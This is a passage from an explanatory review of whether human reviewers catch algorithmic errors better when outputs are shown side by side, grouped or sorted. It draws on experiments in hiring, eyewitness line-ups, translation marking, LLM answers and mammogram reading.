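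Harris and colleagues directly tested whether witnesses discount shared features in two preregistered experiments, with 4,915 and 1,964 participants, and the results fit the theory. The criminal had a distinctive facial feature, and the fillers had either an identical feature or a similar one. When the innocent suspect's feature only matched the description, witnesses did better with similar fillers, picking the guilty suspect more often and the innocent one no more often, presumably because the exact feature was still a useful clue. When the innocent suspect's feature was identical to the criminal's, and so was no longer a clue, witnesses did better with fillers who had the identical feature.

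The advantage of simultaneous line-ups over sequential ones is less certain. Three early studies that measured discrimination properly all favoured the simultaneous format, but some later researchers have found little or no difference.

### A test with job candidates

*When Performance Trumps Gender Bias* (Bohnet, van Geen and Bazerman, 2012) reports the best-known experiment on joint evaluation in hiring. The researchers varied the format, and the mistakes came from people's stereotypes rather than an algorithm.

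First, 180 American students, the "employees", did two rounds of a task, either adding up two-digit numbers or finding words in a grid of letters. Another 554 students acted as employers. Each employer saw the gender and first-round score of one or two employees and earned $1 for every correct answer the chosen employee had given in the second round. Employers could also reject the employees shown and take a random one from the pool. Everyone knew that the average first-round score was 10.

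In separate evaluation, the employer saw one person, a man or a woman, who had scored 9 or 10. In joint evaluation, the employer saw a man and a woman, one with a 9 and the other with a 10. Gender made no significant difference to how well employees did in either task.

In the adding task, 65% of employers who saw only a man who scored 9 hired him, while 44% of those who saw only a woman who scored 10 hired her. When employers saw both, 57% chose the woman, 3% chose the man and the rest took a random employee. Across both tasks, about 51% of employers hired the below-average employee in separate evaluation, compared with about 8% in joint evaluation. Some of that drop is automatic because joint evaluation offered three choices instead of two. But employers picking at random would have hired a given employee 50% of the time in separate evaluation and 33% in joint evaluation, which is still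 far above 8%.

Bohnet and colleagues suggest that comparison pushes people from intuition towards reasoning, or that a second person's score gives them more evidence against the stereotype. Evaluability alone isn't a good explanation, because employers who saw a 9 on its own already knew it was below average, and half of them still hired the person. Perhaps the loss was too small to bother about, since hiring a 9 instead of an average employee would cost about a dollar at most. Seeing a 10 next to a 9 also makes the decision almost trivial, whereas a recruiter with two CVs rarely has one accurate number for each.

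In a smaller control experiment, 110 employers learned how the employee had done in the round that determined their pay. In the adding task, they then hired 35% of the men and 41% of the women. Employers no longer favoured men when they did not have to predict performance, so the bias in the main experiment probably came from beliefs about performance rather than a dislike of hiring women for arithmetic.

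The evidence that format matters is stronger for performance than for gender. Employers favoured the stereotypically suited gender in separate evaluation and showed no such preference in joint evaluation (32% against 31%). But when Bohnet and colleagues estimated both effects in the same model, only the format's effect on the weight given to performance remained statistically significant.

People who compare candidates side by side can still be influenced by appearance and gender. In *Race, Gender and Beauty* (2020), an experiment on online hiring, participants chose from two, four or eight candidates at a time. Whatever the number, they hired attractive candidates and women more often. Attractiveness made no detectable difference among participants who saw each candidate's past performance, but the preference for women remained. This does not contradict Bohnet and colleagues, because no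 participants judged candidates one at a time, and the bias might have been larger if they had.

A natural experiment on university promotions provides some support from real decisions. Researchers calculated that joint evaluation would raise a Black or Hispanic academic's likelihood of promotion by 16.2%. However, cases were not randomly assigned, so those judged together may have differed in other ways from those judged alone. Of 289 professors who had served on promotion committees, 17% expected joint evaluation to improve the outcomes of underrepresented minorities, while 43% expected separate evaluation to do so.

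### A standard that drifts

Comparison can also help for a purely statistical reason, even if the reviewer reads and weighs each CV exactly as she would have done alone. Suppose that her judgement of an applicant is the sum of three things:

judgement = true quality + standard + noise

The standard is how generous the reviewer is at the time. It varies with her mood, her tiredness and the cases she has just read, with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 10 points. The noise is specific to one reading of one CV, arising for example when she skims a line, and has a standard deviation of 5 points. Suppose an algorithm has wrongly ranked an applicant whose true quality is 62 above one whose true quality is 70.

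If she judges the two applicants on separate occasions, each gets a different standard and different noise. The difference between her two judgements averages 8 points, with a variance of 10² + 10² + 5² + 5² = 250 and so a standard deviation of 15.8. The better applicant is rated higher if the difference is above zero. For a bell curve, the probability of that is Φ(8/15.8), or about 69%, where Φ converts a position on the bell curve into a share (the reverse of Z).

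If she judges them together, the same standard applies to both and cancels:

(70 + standard + noise₁) − (62 + standard + noise₂) = 8 + noise₁ − noise₂

The variance is now only 5² + 5² = 50, a standard deviation of 7.1, and the better applicant comes out ahead about 87% of the time.

If the reviewer objects whenever her own order differs from the algorithm's, these are also her hit rates. When the algorithm is right, she objects by mistake 31% of the time if she sees the applicants on separate occasions and 13% of the time if she sees them together. Her sensitivity, d′, therefore rises from about 1.0 to about 2.3, although she has learned nothing new about either applicant.

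The gain depends on how much of her inconsistency is drift.

| Standard deviation of drift | Standard deviation of noise | Better applicant ahead, separate occasions | Better applicant ahead, together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 69% | 87% |
| 5 | 10 | 69% | 71% |
| 2 | 5 | 85% | 87% |

The first two reviewers are equally reliable on separate occasions, but the second gains almost nothing from comparison because most of her errors come from misreading individual CVs. The third gains little because her standard is already steady. An employer could find out which kind of reviewer it has by asking her to judge some CVs again, both later the same day and weeks later.

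Judging options on separate occasions is also an extreme case. Hsee and colleagues describe joint and separate evaluation as the ends of a continuum, because people who see options one after another may remember the earlier ones. A reviewer who reads two CVs within ten minutes will apply nearly the same standard to both. In the first example, if her standards for the two have a correlation of 0.8, she rates the better applicant higher about 80% of the time. An experiment should therefore find that showing a pair on one screen has a smaller benefit over showing them on consecutive screens than over showing them a week apart.

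Comparing two applicants also hides an error that shifts both scores by the same amount. Suppose the algorithm ranks them correctly but scores them 90 and 82 instead of 70 and 62. The gap is still 8 points, so a reviewer who only compares the applicants with each other will not notice the error. To detect it, she has to check the scores against her own sense of the applicants' quality, and any drift in her standard, which would cancel out in a comparison, affects that judgment.

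Judging both together makes it harder for her to notice that both scores are 20 points too high. To detect this error, she could compare the average of her two judgements with the average of the algorithm's scores. If she judges both at once, the drift her judgements share stays in her average, which has a standard deviation of √(100 + 12.5) = 10.6 points. If she judges them weeks apart, the drift partly averages out and the standard deviation falls to √(125/2) = 7.9 points. Her sensitivity to the 20-point error is about 1.9 when she judges them together and 2.5 when she judges them weeks apart.

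### How comparison misleads

Seeing one applicant may change the judgement of the other, contrary to the model's assumption. In Hsee's study, students who saw the small dictionary alone valued it at $24, while those who saw it next to one with twice as many entries valued the same dictionary at $19. This is a contrast effect, in which an option looks worse beside a better one or better beside a worse one.

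When a reviewer compares two applicants, a contrast effect may make them seem further apart than they are. This can't change their order, but it can lead the reviewer to make level errors, which matter when the employer uses a threshold. If the threshold is 75, for example, a recruiter may overrule a correct score of 78 because the applicant looks like a 72 beside an outstanding rival.

Comparison may also lead people to weigh the wrong things. In Hsee's experiments, people gave more weight to attributes that were hard to judge alone when they saw a second option, but these attributes need not be important. The 70 KY programs could have been 70 trivial exercises. Hsee and Zhang (2004), in *Distinction Bias*, argue that people often choose between options side by side but then experience the chosen one on its own. They may give up something valuable for a difference they will never notice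 again. A recruiter who sees typing speeds of 70 and 75 words a minute side by side may prefer the faster typist, although no manager who worked with only one of them would care about the difference.

With three or more options, an irrelevant one can affect the choice between the others. For example, a recruiter might be unable to decide between applicant A, who has nine years in payroll and an interview score of 6, and applicant B, who has five years and a score of 9. The software then adds applicant C, who has eight years and a score of 5. C is worse than A on both counts but has more experience than B. C should not get the job, but including C may make A look like the safer choice. Psychologists call an option like C a decoy.

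*Adding Asymmetrically Dominated Alternatives* (Huber, Payne and Puto, 1982) demonstrated the effect. Students chose among products such as cars, restaurants and beers, and adding an option that resembled C tended to raise the share who chose the option that resembled A. If the students had chosen on merit alone, adding an option would not have made an existing one more popular. In the first two experiments of *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations With Multiple Alternatives* (2017), adding a decoy as a third option to the kind of pairs Hsee studied also changed the pattern of preference reversals.

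Frederick, Lee and Baskin later found in *The Limits of Attraction* (2014) that the effect appeared mainly when numbers described the options, and usually vanished when people saw pictures or tried the products themselves. Decoys are therefore more of a concern when a dashboard reduces each applicant to a row of scores than when a recruiter reads full CVs. A decoy can appear without anyone planting it, because a shortlist includes whoever scored next highest, and that person may well be similar to a higher-ranked applicant but slightly weaker.

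A reviewer who compares may also choose the best of a bad set. The psychologist Gary Wells proposed in 1984 that witnesses at a line-up tend to pick whoever looks most like the criminal, even if the criminal isn't there. In a 1985 experiment with a staged crime, Lindsay and Wells found that witnesses wrongly identified the innocent suspect 43% of the time when they saw the faces together and 17% when they saw them one at a time. They identified the guilty suspect 58% and 50% of the time, respectively, a difference that was not statistically significant. Many American police forces later adopted line-ups that show faces one at a time.

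Wixted and Mickes interpret the evidence differently. In later reviews, sequential line-ups reduced correct identifications as well as false ones, as would happen if witnesses only became more reluctant to choose anyone. In the terms used for reviewers, the format raised the criterion c without necessarily improving d′. They recommend keeping the format in which people discriminate best and asking for more certainty before anyone makes an identification.

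Our recruiter would still see the five CVs side by side, but she could reject them all. Bohnet and colleagues gave the employers in their study this option, and 37% of those who saw two employees chose neither. If the recruiter could only pick the best of the five, she couldn't record that none of them has the certificate.

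## Do people find more errors when outputs are shown side by side?

Reviewers judge machine outputs more consistently when they see them side by side, but there is little evidence that they find more of the errors. None of the closest experiments fully tests this. Translators have marked errors in machine translations shown side by side and one at a time, but there was no answer key to check their marks against. People estimating apartment prices have reviewed their estimates both ways and could be scored against true prices, but the estimates were their own rather than a machine's. Researchers have also shown people an AI model's two best answers, but compared them with people who saw no answer rather than with people who saw one.

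### Translation errors, singly and in pairs

Song, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment*, worked with professional translators who regularly mark errors in machine translations. The translator highlights each error, gives it a category such as accuracy or fluency, and rates it major or minor. The translation usually loses five points for a major error and one for a minor error.

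The translators marked errors in two formats. In one, they saw a single translation. In the other, they saw two systems' translations of the same text and marked the errors in both. In a third, preference-only format, they saw two translations and said only whether one was better, much better or about the same. The texts were 377 news passages translated from Chinese into English and 104 from English into German. For each language pair, Song and colleagues chose five pairs of systems that an automatic measure rated as similar in quality, so the comparisons were hard. The same three translators judged each translation in every format.

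| | One at a time | Side by side, marking errors | Side by side, preference only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement between translators, Chinese to English | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| Agreement between translators, English to German | 0.23 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Consistency, Chinese to English, systems shown together | 27% | 68% | – |
| Consistency, English to German, systems shown together | 45% | 79% | – |
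| Consistency, Chinese to English, systems not shown together | 27% | 47% | – |
| Consistency, English to German, systems not shown together | 46% | 64% | – |

Agreement here is Krippendorff's alpha, which measures whether the three translators put two translations in the same order. It is 0 if they agree no more than they would by chance and 1 if they always agree. Song and colleagues concede that neither side-by-side format significantly increased agreement among these experts, although the rise for German looks substantial.

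Marking errors side by side raised agreement more when the two systems produced similar wording. For these texts, alpha rose from 0.28 to 0.42 for German and from 0.21 to 0.23 for Chinese. When the wording was less similar, alpha rose from 0.22 to 0.29 for German and did not rise for Chinese. This fits Gentner and Markman's finding that people spot differences more easily between similar things, although each of these groups contained only two pairs of systems. The gain was also smallest for the longest passages, where agreement fell slightly for Chinese. Those passages averaged about 50 words for Chinese and 130 for German, and most CVs are longer.

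The larger change was in consistency. Two systems often make the same mistake in the same words. When a translator marked an error in wording that two translations shared, Song and colleagues checked how often the translator marked it in both. Averaged over both languages and over stricter and looser definitions of a match, consistency rose by 38 percentage points for systems that translators saw together. (The abstract gives 38.5%, apparently a slip for the 38.05% in the introduction.) It also rose by 19.5 points for systems they never saw together.

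The second gain, of 19.5 points, cannot come from direct comparison. Song and colleagues suggest that seeing pairs sharpened the translators' general standards. But the translators marked single translations in 2023 and pairs in 2024, so they may just have had more practice or remembered some of the texts. If practice or memory explains that gain, showing two translations together added only about 19 points more.

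Translators can become more consistent without finding more true errors. Suppose two translations share ten errors. A translator who sees them separately finds four in each, but only two of these are the same. She has marked six different errors, two of them in both translations, so her consistency is 33%. If she sees the translations together and marks the same four errors in both, her consistency is 100%. She still finds four of the ten errors in each translation, but the number she misses in both rises from four to six.

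The number of marks suggests that something like this may have happened. Translators marked an average of 2,936 errors each in the translations from Chinese when they saw them singly and 2,642 when they saw them in pairs. For German, the averages were 900 and 946. The Chinese averages include one translator who marked about 6,900 errors in pairs, whose work Song and colleagues excluded from their main results. The published means and standard deviations imply that the other seven averaged about 2,000 errors in pairs and at least 2,500 singly. Without an answer key, we can't tell whether the extra marks on single translations were real errors or false alarms.

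Some evidence suggests that translators found errors in side-by-side pairs that they had overlooked when they saw translations one at a time. They marked more major accuracy errors in the translations from Chinese when they saw them in pairs. Part of the increase came from relabelling, because they now marked some style or terminology errors as accuracy errors. But when Song and colleagues read 50 passages from one system, they found many accuracy errors that translators had marked only in pairs. They had picked the system with the largest increase, however, and they do not report a matching search for errors that translators caught one at a time but missed in pairs.

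Consistency still helps when checking a ranking. A recruiter who notices an unexplained gap in one CV but overlooks the same gap in another may reverse a ranking that was correct. Seeing the CVs together should prevent some of these false alarms, even if she finds no more real errors. The translators' scores fit this idea. They gave two translations the same score 7% of the time when marking them singly, but 17% of the time for Chinese and 12% for German when marking them in pairs, perhaps because they stopped penalising one system for a mistake that both had made.

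Song and colleagues estimate that asking reviewers only which translation they prefer costs about a third less than having them mark errors in one translation at a time. They do not report how long reviewers took to mark errors side by side, so their study cannot show whether reviewers catch more errors per hour in one format than in the other.

### Which pairs should a reviewer see?

With 200 applicants, there are 19,900 possible pairs, and a reviewer can look at only a few. Grgić-Hlača, Ali and colleagues (2024), in *(De)Noise*, tested whether the choice of pairs matters. After practicing on ten apartments with the real prices given, 643 Americans estimated the prices of 30 New York apartments from facts such as floor area and number of bedrooms. Each participant then reviewed their estimates in one of five randomly assigned ways.

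| How people reviewed their estimates | Share of the 30 estimates changed | Average improvement per estimate |
|---|---|---|
| One at a time | 29% | $7,600 |
| One at a time, with a machine's price estimate | 67% | $104,900 |
| 15 random pairs | 29% | $400 |
| 15 pairs chosen by an algorithm | 39% | $33,100 |
| 15 pairs chosen by an algorithm, with the reason | 43% | $28,100 |

When people reviewed apartments one at a time or in random pairs, the estimates did not move closer to the real listing prices by a statistically significant amount.

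Comparing those two groups comes closest here to isolating the effect of format, and it showed no benefit from pairs. On average, random pairs improved estimates by $7,100 less than one-at-a-time review, with a 95% confidence interval from $18,900 less to $4,600 more, which rules out a large benefit from random pairs on this task. The comparison was not perfectly even, because people who reviewed random pairs saw some apartments two or three times and about a third of them not at all, and they also took longer.

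People changed 44% of the estimates they reviewed in random pairs, compared with 29% of those they reviewed one at a time, and the changes they made in pairs were larger. These revisions brought the estimates no closer to the real prices, so counting revisions alone would have made the format look effective.

Random pairs may have failed because most of them were already in the right order. If 5% of the pairs in a ranking are in the wrong order, 15 random pairs will contain fewer than one such error on average. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues therefore used an algorithm to select pairs that were more likely to be wrong. For each of 1,000 pairs of apartments, they asked 20 other people which apartment was more expensive, and they trained the algorithm to predict the majority's answer. It then selected pairs where the participant's order differed from its prediction. Although the algorithm was trained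 only on people's opinions, its predicted order matched the real prices for 88.5% of pairs.

People who reviewed these pairs improved significantly more than people who reviewed apartments one at a time. Telling them that most people would disagree with their order made no detectable difference, so seeing the pair seems to have been enough of a hint. But this result doesn't separate the effect of the format from the effect of the choice of apartments, because nobody saw the suspicious apartments one at a time, which might also have helped.

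The machine's price estimates helped about three times as much as the chosen pairs of apartments. One likely reason is that people generally tended to underestimate prices, which an outside estimate reveals but a comparison between two apartments does not. The machine's advice was also good, whereas in a pilot study on predicting whether defendants would reoffend, the machine was right only 58% of the time and its wrong advice steered some people away from correct answers.

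In another pilot, people reviewed all 30 apartments on one page, sorted by their own estimates. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues found no significant difference from one-at-a-time review or random pairs, and dropped the format from the main experiment.

All these people were checking their own estimates, not an algorithm's. They may have been more attached to their own numbers than a recruiter is to a software score, or more willing to admit that they had been guessing. The method would still apply to an algorithmic ranking. An employer could show the recruiter pairs of applicants that the software ranks in one order and a second source, such as past recruiters' judgements, ranks in the opposite order.

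### Several answers from one model

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, generate text partly at random, so the same question can produce different answers. If two answers contradict each other, at least one is wrong, and a reader who sees both can tell this without knowing the right answer. Side-by-side comparison could also reveal errors in rankings. Suppose software ranks an applicant 140th when her CV has two columns and 4th when it has one. Either rank might look plausible alone, but a reviewer who sees both can tell that something has gone wrong.

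Lee, Son and colleagues (2024), in *One vs. Many*, first looked at how often ChatGPT's responses to the same question contradict each other. In September 2023, they asked it 20 questions several times each, sometimes rephrasing the question or asking whether the answer was correct. Some pairs of responses gave different answers or different supporting details, but the most common difference was only in the wording.

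Lee and colleagues then asked 252 people online which European country has the most Nobel laureates in science. After answering, each person read one, two or three AI-written passages and took a short comprehension test. The researchers had edited each passage to name either the United Kingdom (the correct answer) or Germany. They randomly assigned each person to one of the possible sequences of right and wrong passages, and the study covered every sequence.

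The experiment measured trust and comprehension, not how many errors people flagged. People who read contradictory passages rated the AI as less capable than people whose passages agreed, but the two groups had similar comprehension scores. A comprehension benefit from contradictory passages appeared only after Lee and colleagues adjusted for other factors, such as the share of passages that were correct. The benefit was small (0.13 standard deviations), and separate analyses found it for two passages but not for three.

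Even that benefit is hard to interpret, because every contradictory pair contained one right passage and one wrong one. People may have done better because the passages disagreed or because the right answer was on the screen. Three passages may have been too much to read, or may have led people to choose the answer that appeared most often. One participant wrote, "I was confident because Germany came out twice out of the three passages."

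The clearest sign of over-reliance came from people who started with the right answer. Of the 19 who then read only wrong passages, 18 switched to the wrong answer (all three who read one passage, all seven who read two, and eight of the nine who read three). When one of three passages gave the right answer, 11 of 16 switched. One correct passage may therefore have protected some people, but these numbers are too small to be sure. Because this was a comprehension test, some people may also have been reporting what the passages said rather than what they believed.

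Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, measured accuracy on harder questions. They asked OpenAI's GPT-5-mini for its two most likely answers to each question, with a short explanation of each, and showed both to people before they answered. The main comparison covered 122 questions the model was unsure about, on subjects from chemistry to whether a chatbot was behaving suspiciously. Other people answered the same questions without help.

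| | Accuracy without help | Accuracy with two AI answers | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's own answer right (46 questions) | 43.5% | 60.9% | 17.4 points (p = 0.006) |
| Model's own answer wrong (76 questions) | 19.3% | 24.6% | 5.3 points (p = 0.21) |

Xu and colleagues conclude that showing people two answers from the model helped them recognise its correct suggestions but not catch its mistakes. People adopted a suggestion 77% of the time when the model was right and 61% of the time when it was wrong. When the model was wrong, people who adopted a suggestion were correct 22% of the time, presumably because the model's second answer was sometimes right. Those who rejected both suggestions were correct 29% of the time.

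The gain from showing two answers was about 12 points larger when the model was right than when it was wrong, but this difference is less certain than the p-values suggest. The published confidence intervals imply that the true difference could be anywhere from about −2 to 26 points. It is safer to conclude that two answers clearly helped when the model was right and may have helped a little when it was wrong.

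Showing people a second answer can't help much if they ignore it. On 20 questions, most people failed to use a correct suggestion. In the science and logic questions among these, the correct suggestion was often the second one, and Xu and colleagues think people anchored on the first. The raters in Shi and colleagues' larger study had a similar problem, even though they saw the candidate answers in random order.

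Xu and colleagues' experiment can't show what the second AI answer added, because no participant saw only one. The model's first answer alone might have helped people just as much, or hurt them more when it was wrong.

### When outputs share a mistake

Two outputs can expose an error only if they don't both contain it. Suppose software classifies an applicant as suitable or unsuitable and is right 80% of the time. The employer obtains a second output, from another run or another product, which is also right 80% of the time. How much the recruiter learns by comparing them depends on the correlation between their errors. It is 0 if the outputs go wrong independently and 1 if they always go wrong together. If p is the error rate of each output and ρ is the correlation, then:

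probability that both are wrong = p² + ρp(1 − p)

| Correlation between errors | Both right | Both wrong | Outputs disagree | Agreed answers that are wrong | Errors in the first output that disagreement exposes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 64% | 4% | 32% | 6% | 80% |
| 0.5 | 72% | 12% | 16% | 14% | 40% |
| 0.9 | 78% | 18% | 3% | 19% | 8% |
| 1 | 80% | 20% | 0% | 20% | 0% |

If the errors are independent, agreement is good evidence, because only 6% of agreed answers are wrong, compared with 20% of single answers. At a correlation of 0.9, 19% of agreed answers are wrong, so agreement gives the recruiter almost no evidence. She doesn't know the correlation, however. If she assumes the errors are independent, she will be 94% sure of an answer that has an 81% chance of being right, and may stop checking.

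Running the same software twice on the same CV may give a reviewer no new information, because many scoring programs produce exactly the same result each time. Language models vary more between runs, but they can still repeat a mistake learned from their training data. Using a different product is better only if it works differently. If both products look for the word "payroll", both will undervalue an applicant who wrote "wages administration", and their agreement will make her low rank look well founded.

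The same problem arises when people compare different options rather than repeated outputs. Song and colleagues expected side-by-side display to help mainly with errors that appear in only one of two translations. If both systems mistranslate a word in the same way, the reader sees no difference that would draw attention to the error.

A reviewer can also make the same mistake as the software. Ozdaglar, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, model a worker who combines her own evidence with an AI's recommendation. If she doesn't realise that the two overlap, she counts the shared evidence twice, and a more capable AI can then make her less accurate. Zewe (2026), in *A new model helps AI and humans team up effectively*, gives the example of a radiologist who takes an AI's agreement as confirmation of a wrong diagnosis. Agarwal and colleagues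 found that real radiologists treat the AI's reading and their own as independent.

In this model, distrust can partly offset double counting, because someone who gives the AI too little weight also gives less weight to the evidence that both of them have. Ozdaglar and colleagues applied the model to ChatBench, a dataset of people answering questions with AI help. Accuracy rose by 21 percentage points with the help, but people gave the AI's information only about a quarter of the weight they should have. An interface that increases reviewers' trust in an AI could therefore make them less accurate if they don't also learn how much its evidence overlaps with theirs.

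Before relying on a second output, an employer can estimate how correlated its errors are with the first's by counting how often both were wrong on the same past cases with known answers. If that rate is close to each output's overall error rate, the recruiter would gain more from information that neither product used, such as what a former employer says in a phone call.

### Looking for a direct test

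A search of preprints found no experiment that randomly assigned people to see an algorithm's recommendations either together or one at a time, though one may have appeared elsewhere. Large randomised trials of recommendations have varied other things.

*A Job I Like or a Job I Can Get* (2026) describes two field experiments with French job seekers, 18,947 in 2022 and 30,973 in 2023. Each received an email with recommended vacancies. The researchers randomised which algorithm chose the vacancies and what extra information appeared with them, but not whether people saw the vacancies together or one at a time. The job seekers were also looking for suitable work, not checking the algorithm for mistakes.

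*Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human-AI Complementarity* (2024) studies a task closer to our recruiter's. In an online hiring game, participants had private information that the algorithm lacked, and the researchers randomised the rule that produced the recommendations. People made better decisions when the recommendations complemented their private information than when the algorithm simply gave its best prediction. With the complementary recommendations, they also did better than either people or the algorithm alone. But the experiment did not vary how many cases people saw at once.

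A direct test would not have to be large. Suppose reviewers catch 50% of wrong recommendations when they see them one at a time. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 60% when recommendations are shown side by side, researchers would need about 385 judgements of wrong recommendations in each format. If one recommendation in five is wrong, that means about 1,900 recommendations per format, and somewhat more if each reviewer judges many, because one person's judgements tend to be similar. Shi and colleagues' study of AI errors was several times larger.

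To test this, researchers would have to plant both misordering errors and level errors, because seeing applicants side by side might make one kind easier to find and the other harder. They would also have to give both groups the same time per applicant and record false alarms as well as errors found. Otherwise, a format that only made people revise more, as random pairs did with apartment prices, could look like an improvement.

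## Does it help to group similar cases together?

Grouping similar cases should make it easier to notice one that doesn't belong, but harder to notice a mistake that the whole group shares. No published experiment seems to have tested this by varying how similar the cases in an algorithmically ranked group are. The nearest evidence comes from studies of radiologists reading the same X-rays in different orders and of people searching for rare targets, such as weapons in luggage. It suggests that grouping brings modest gains at best, and that sorting cases by the algorithm's label can make its rarest errors easier to miss.

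### What the members have in common

Suppose the recruiter groups together the five applicants who have five to seven years in payroll and the same certificate. Their scores should be close. If four score between 78 and 84 and the fifth scores 41, she has a reason to open the fifth file. Because the CVs line up so well (the structural alignment described earlier), she should quickly find what caused the error.

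Grouping similar cases can expose inconsistent decisions. Privacy International's *Humanless Resources?* reports tests in which the same hiring algorithm gave identical CVs different scores on different attempts. A reviewer would notice this only if the copies were shown together. Lawyers reviewing documents for a court case also batch near-duplicates, so that an email marked confidential stands out beside an almost identical one that isn't. However, grouping doesn't reveal an error that affects every case in the group.

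The recruiter could instead look at a dozen applicants whom the software labelled "low fit". Someone who has run a payroll for nine years should look out of place among people who have never run one, so this grouping can reveal omission errors. People who check labelled photographs often work this way, scanning a grid of pictures labelled "cat" for a fox. The method depends on errors being rare, because a fox doesn't look odd when half the "cats" are foxes. Measurements of how many more errors people catch with label grids or batches of near-duplicates are hard to find.

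Grouping candidates by demographic can also hide errors that affect a whole group. Salem, Desai and Gupta (2022), in *Don't let Ricci v. DeStefano Hold You Back*, discuss a model in which the scores of everyone in a demographic group are biased in the same way, so they rank people correctly within each group but not across groups. In their example, Adam and John are white men who scored 90% and 83%, so Adam is the better candidate. Tia, a Latina, scored 85%, and there may be no way to tell confidently whether Adam is better than her. If this model is right, a recruiter who sees only Latina applicants can check their order, but she would have to compare Tia with someone like John to see that the Latina applicants' scores are all too low. Salem and colleagues find the model too coarse, since members of one group do not all face the same bias.

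Choosing whom to review by demographic group may also waste the reviewer's time. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) compares ways of selecting hiring decisions for a person to check. When the reviewer could check 5% of the decisions, a selection by group included 6% of the candidates the algorithm had harmed, the same as a random selection, while a selection of the decisions with the largest estimated bias included 55%. To reach half of the harmed candidates, the reviewer would have to check 32% of decisions when selecting by group, but 1% when selecting by estimated bias. These figures count all harmed candidates whose decisions reached the reviewer, whether or not she would have recognised the harm.

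*Does Fair Ranking Improve Minority Outcomes?* (2020) reports an experiment in which participants saw a ranked list of ten candidates for jobs such as moving furniture or staffing an event, and chose their top four. The researchers varied the ranking algorithm and swapped the candidates' genders. They did not vary how similar the ten candidates were, so the experiment does not test whether grouping similar cases helps.

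### Mammograms in order of density

Radiologists in screening programmes read mammograms, which are X-rays of the breast, in long batches. *Enhancing Radiologist Reading Performance by Ordering Screening Mammograms* (Gommers, Verboom and colleagues, 2024) tested whether placing similar mammograms next to each other helps. The idea comes from research on vision. After people look at one texture for a while, their eyes and brain adjust to it, and anything unusual may stand out more.

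Thirteen Dutch radiologists each read the mammograms of the same 150 women three times, with at least two weeks between sessions. In one session the order was random. In another it ran from the least dense breasts to the densest, as measured by software. In the remaining session, a neural network had arranged the examinations so that each looked as much as possible like the one before. The radiologists always saw one woman's mammograms at a time, so only the order changed. They gave each woman a suspicion score from 0 to 100 and decided whether to recall her for more tests.

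| | Random order | By density | By resemblance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area under the curve | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| Women with cancer recalled | 81% | 81% | 80% |
| Women without cancer recalled | 14% | 11% | 16% |
| Median reading time | 27.9 seconds | 24.3 seconds | 28.4 seconds |

The area under the curve is the probability that a randomly chosen woman with cancer gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen woman without it. It rose for 12 of the 13 radiologists when they read by density. The average gain was statistically significant (p = 0.009) but small, equivalent to a rise in d′ from about 2.0 to 2.1. The radiologists did not find more cancers. They may have raised fewer false alarms, but that difference (p = 0.04) was not significant at the study's threshold of 0.025.

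The saving in time looks more useful. The typical radiologist in the study reads 11,000 examinations a year, so saving 3.6 seconds on each would save 11 hours. But Gommers's doctoral thesis, *Improving Screening Mammography Interpretation* (2026), shows that the individual results were mixed. Eight radiologists read faster when examinations were grouped by density, and five read more slowly. The significance test treated the 150 examinations, not the 13 radiologists, as the sample, so it provides little evidence of how many other radiologists would speed up.

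It's also unclear whether the similarity of neighboring cases produced the gain. Dense breasts are harder to read, so the density order ran from easy cases to hard ones, which might have helped on its own. Reading from most to least dense would have separated the two explanations, but the researchers couldn't fit in a fourth session.

Ordering the images by resemblance grouped similar ones most directly, but it did not help. This may not have been a fair test, because half the women in the study had cancer and the neural network's order happened to begin with 22 of them in a row. Gommers and colleagues think such long runs made the radiologists doubt themselves. The runs would be much shorter in real screening, because the Dutch programme finds cancer in about 7 of every 1,000 women.

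As a side effect of reading by density, radiologists rated breasts as denser when they had just seen less dense ones. This resembles the contrast effect in Hsee's dictionary experiment. A recruiter who reads applicants from weakest to strongest might likewise overrate most of them.

None of this involved checking an algorithm's errors, and there is no obvious reason for the eye to adapt to CVs as it does to breast tissue. Reading a batch without interruption has a simpler benefit that may apply better to CVs. According to *Does it matter for the radiologists’ performance*, earlier studies found that radiologists who read this way recalled fewer women and detected cancer just as often. The same paper warns that reading hundreds of mammograms in a row may tire radiologists.

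### Rare errors in a sorted pile

People are more likely to miss something when it is rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* describes an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which people looked for targets in a simulated baggage check. When the share of trials with a target fell from 50% to 1%, the miss rate rose four-fold. Trained radiologists and airport security officers show the effect too. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that untrained people can miss 40% or more of targets when they appear in 10% of trials or fewer.

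Sorting cases by the algorithm's label changes how common errors are in each pile. Suppose 1,000 people apply for a job and 100 of them are suitable. The software labels 170 applicants "high fit", of whom 80 are suitable, and 830 "low fit", of whom 20 are suitable. In a mixed pile, 11% of the labels are wrong (110 of 1,000). If the employer sorts the applicants by label, 53% of the labels in the high-fit pile are wrong (90 of 170), compared with 2.4% in the low-fit pile (20 of 830).

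Suppose a recruiter checks all the labels with a sensitivity (d′) of 1.5. In the mixed pile, her criterion c is 0.5, so she is somewhat reluctant to object. Her criterion drops to 0 in the high-fit pile, where she keeps finding errors, and rises to 1 in the low-fit pile, where she almost never finds one.

| | Mixed pile | Sorted piles |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong "high fit" labels flagged (of 90) | 54 | 70 |
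| Wrong "low fit" labels flagged (of 20) | 12 | 8 |
| Right "high fit" labels flagged by mistake (of 80) | 8 | 18 |
| Right "low fit" labels flagged by mistake (of 810) | 86 | 32 |

Sorting improves the recruiter's performance by the usual measures. She catches 78 of the 110 errors instead of 66, and raises about 50 false alarms instead of 94. But she flags only 8 of the 20 suitable applicants whom the software rejected, and wrongly flags 18 suitable applicants whom it accepted. If each flag reverses the software's decision, sorting reduces the number of suitable applicants who go forward from 84 to 70, and the number of unsuitable ones from about 122 to 53. An employer with few interview slots might accept that tradeoff, but one that struggles to fill the job would not.

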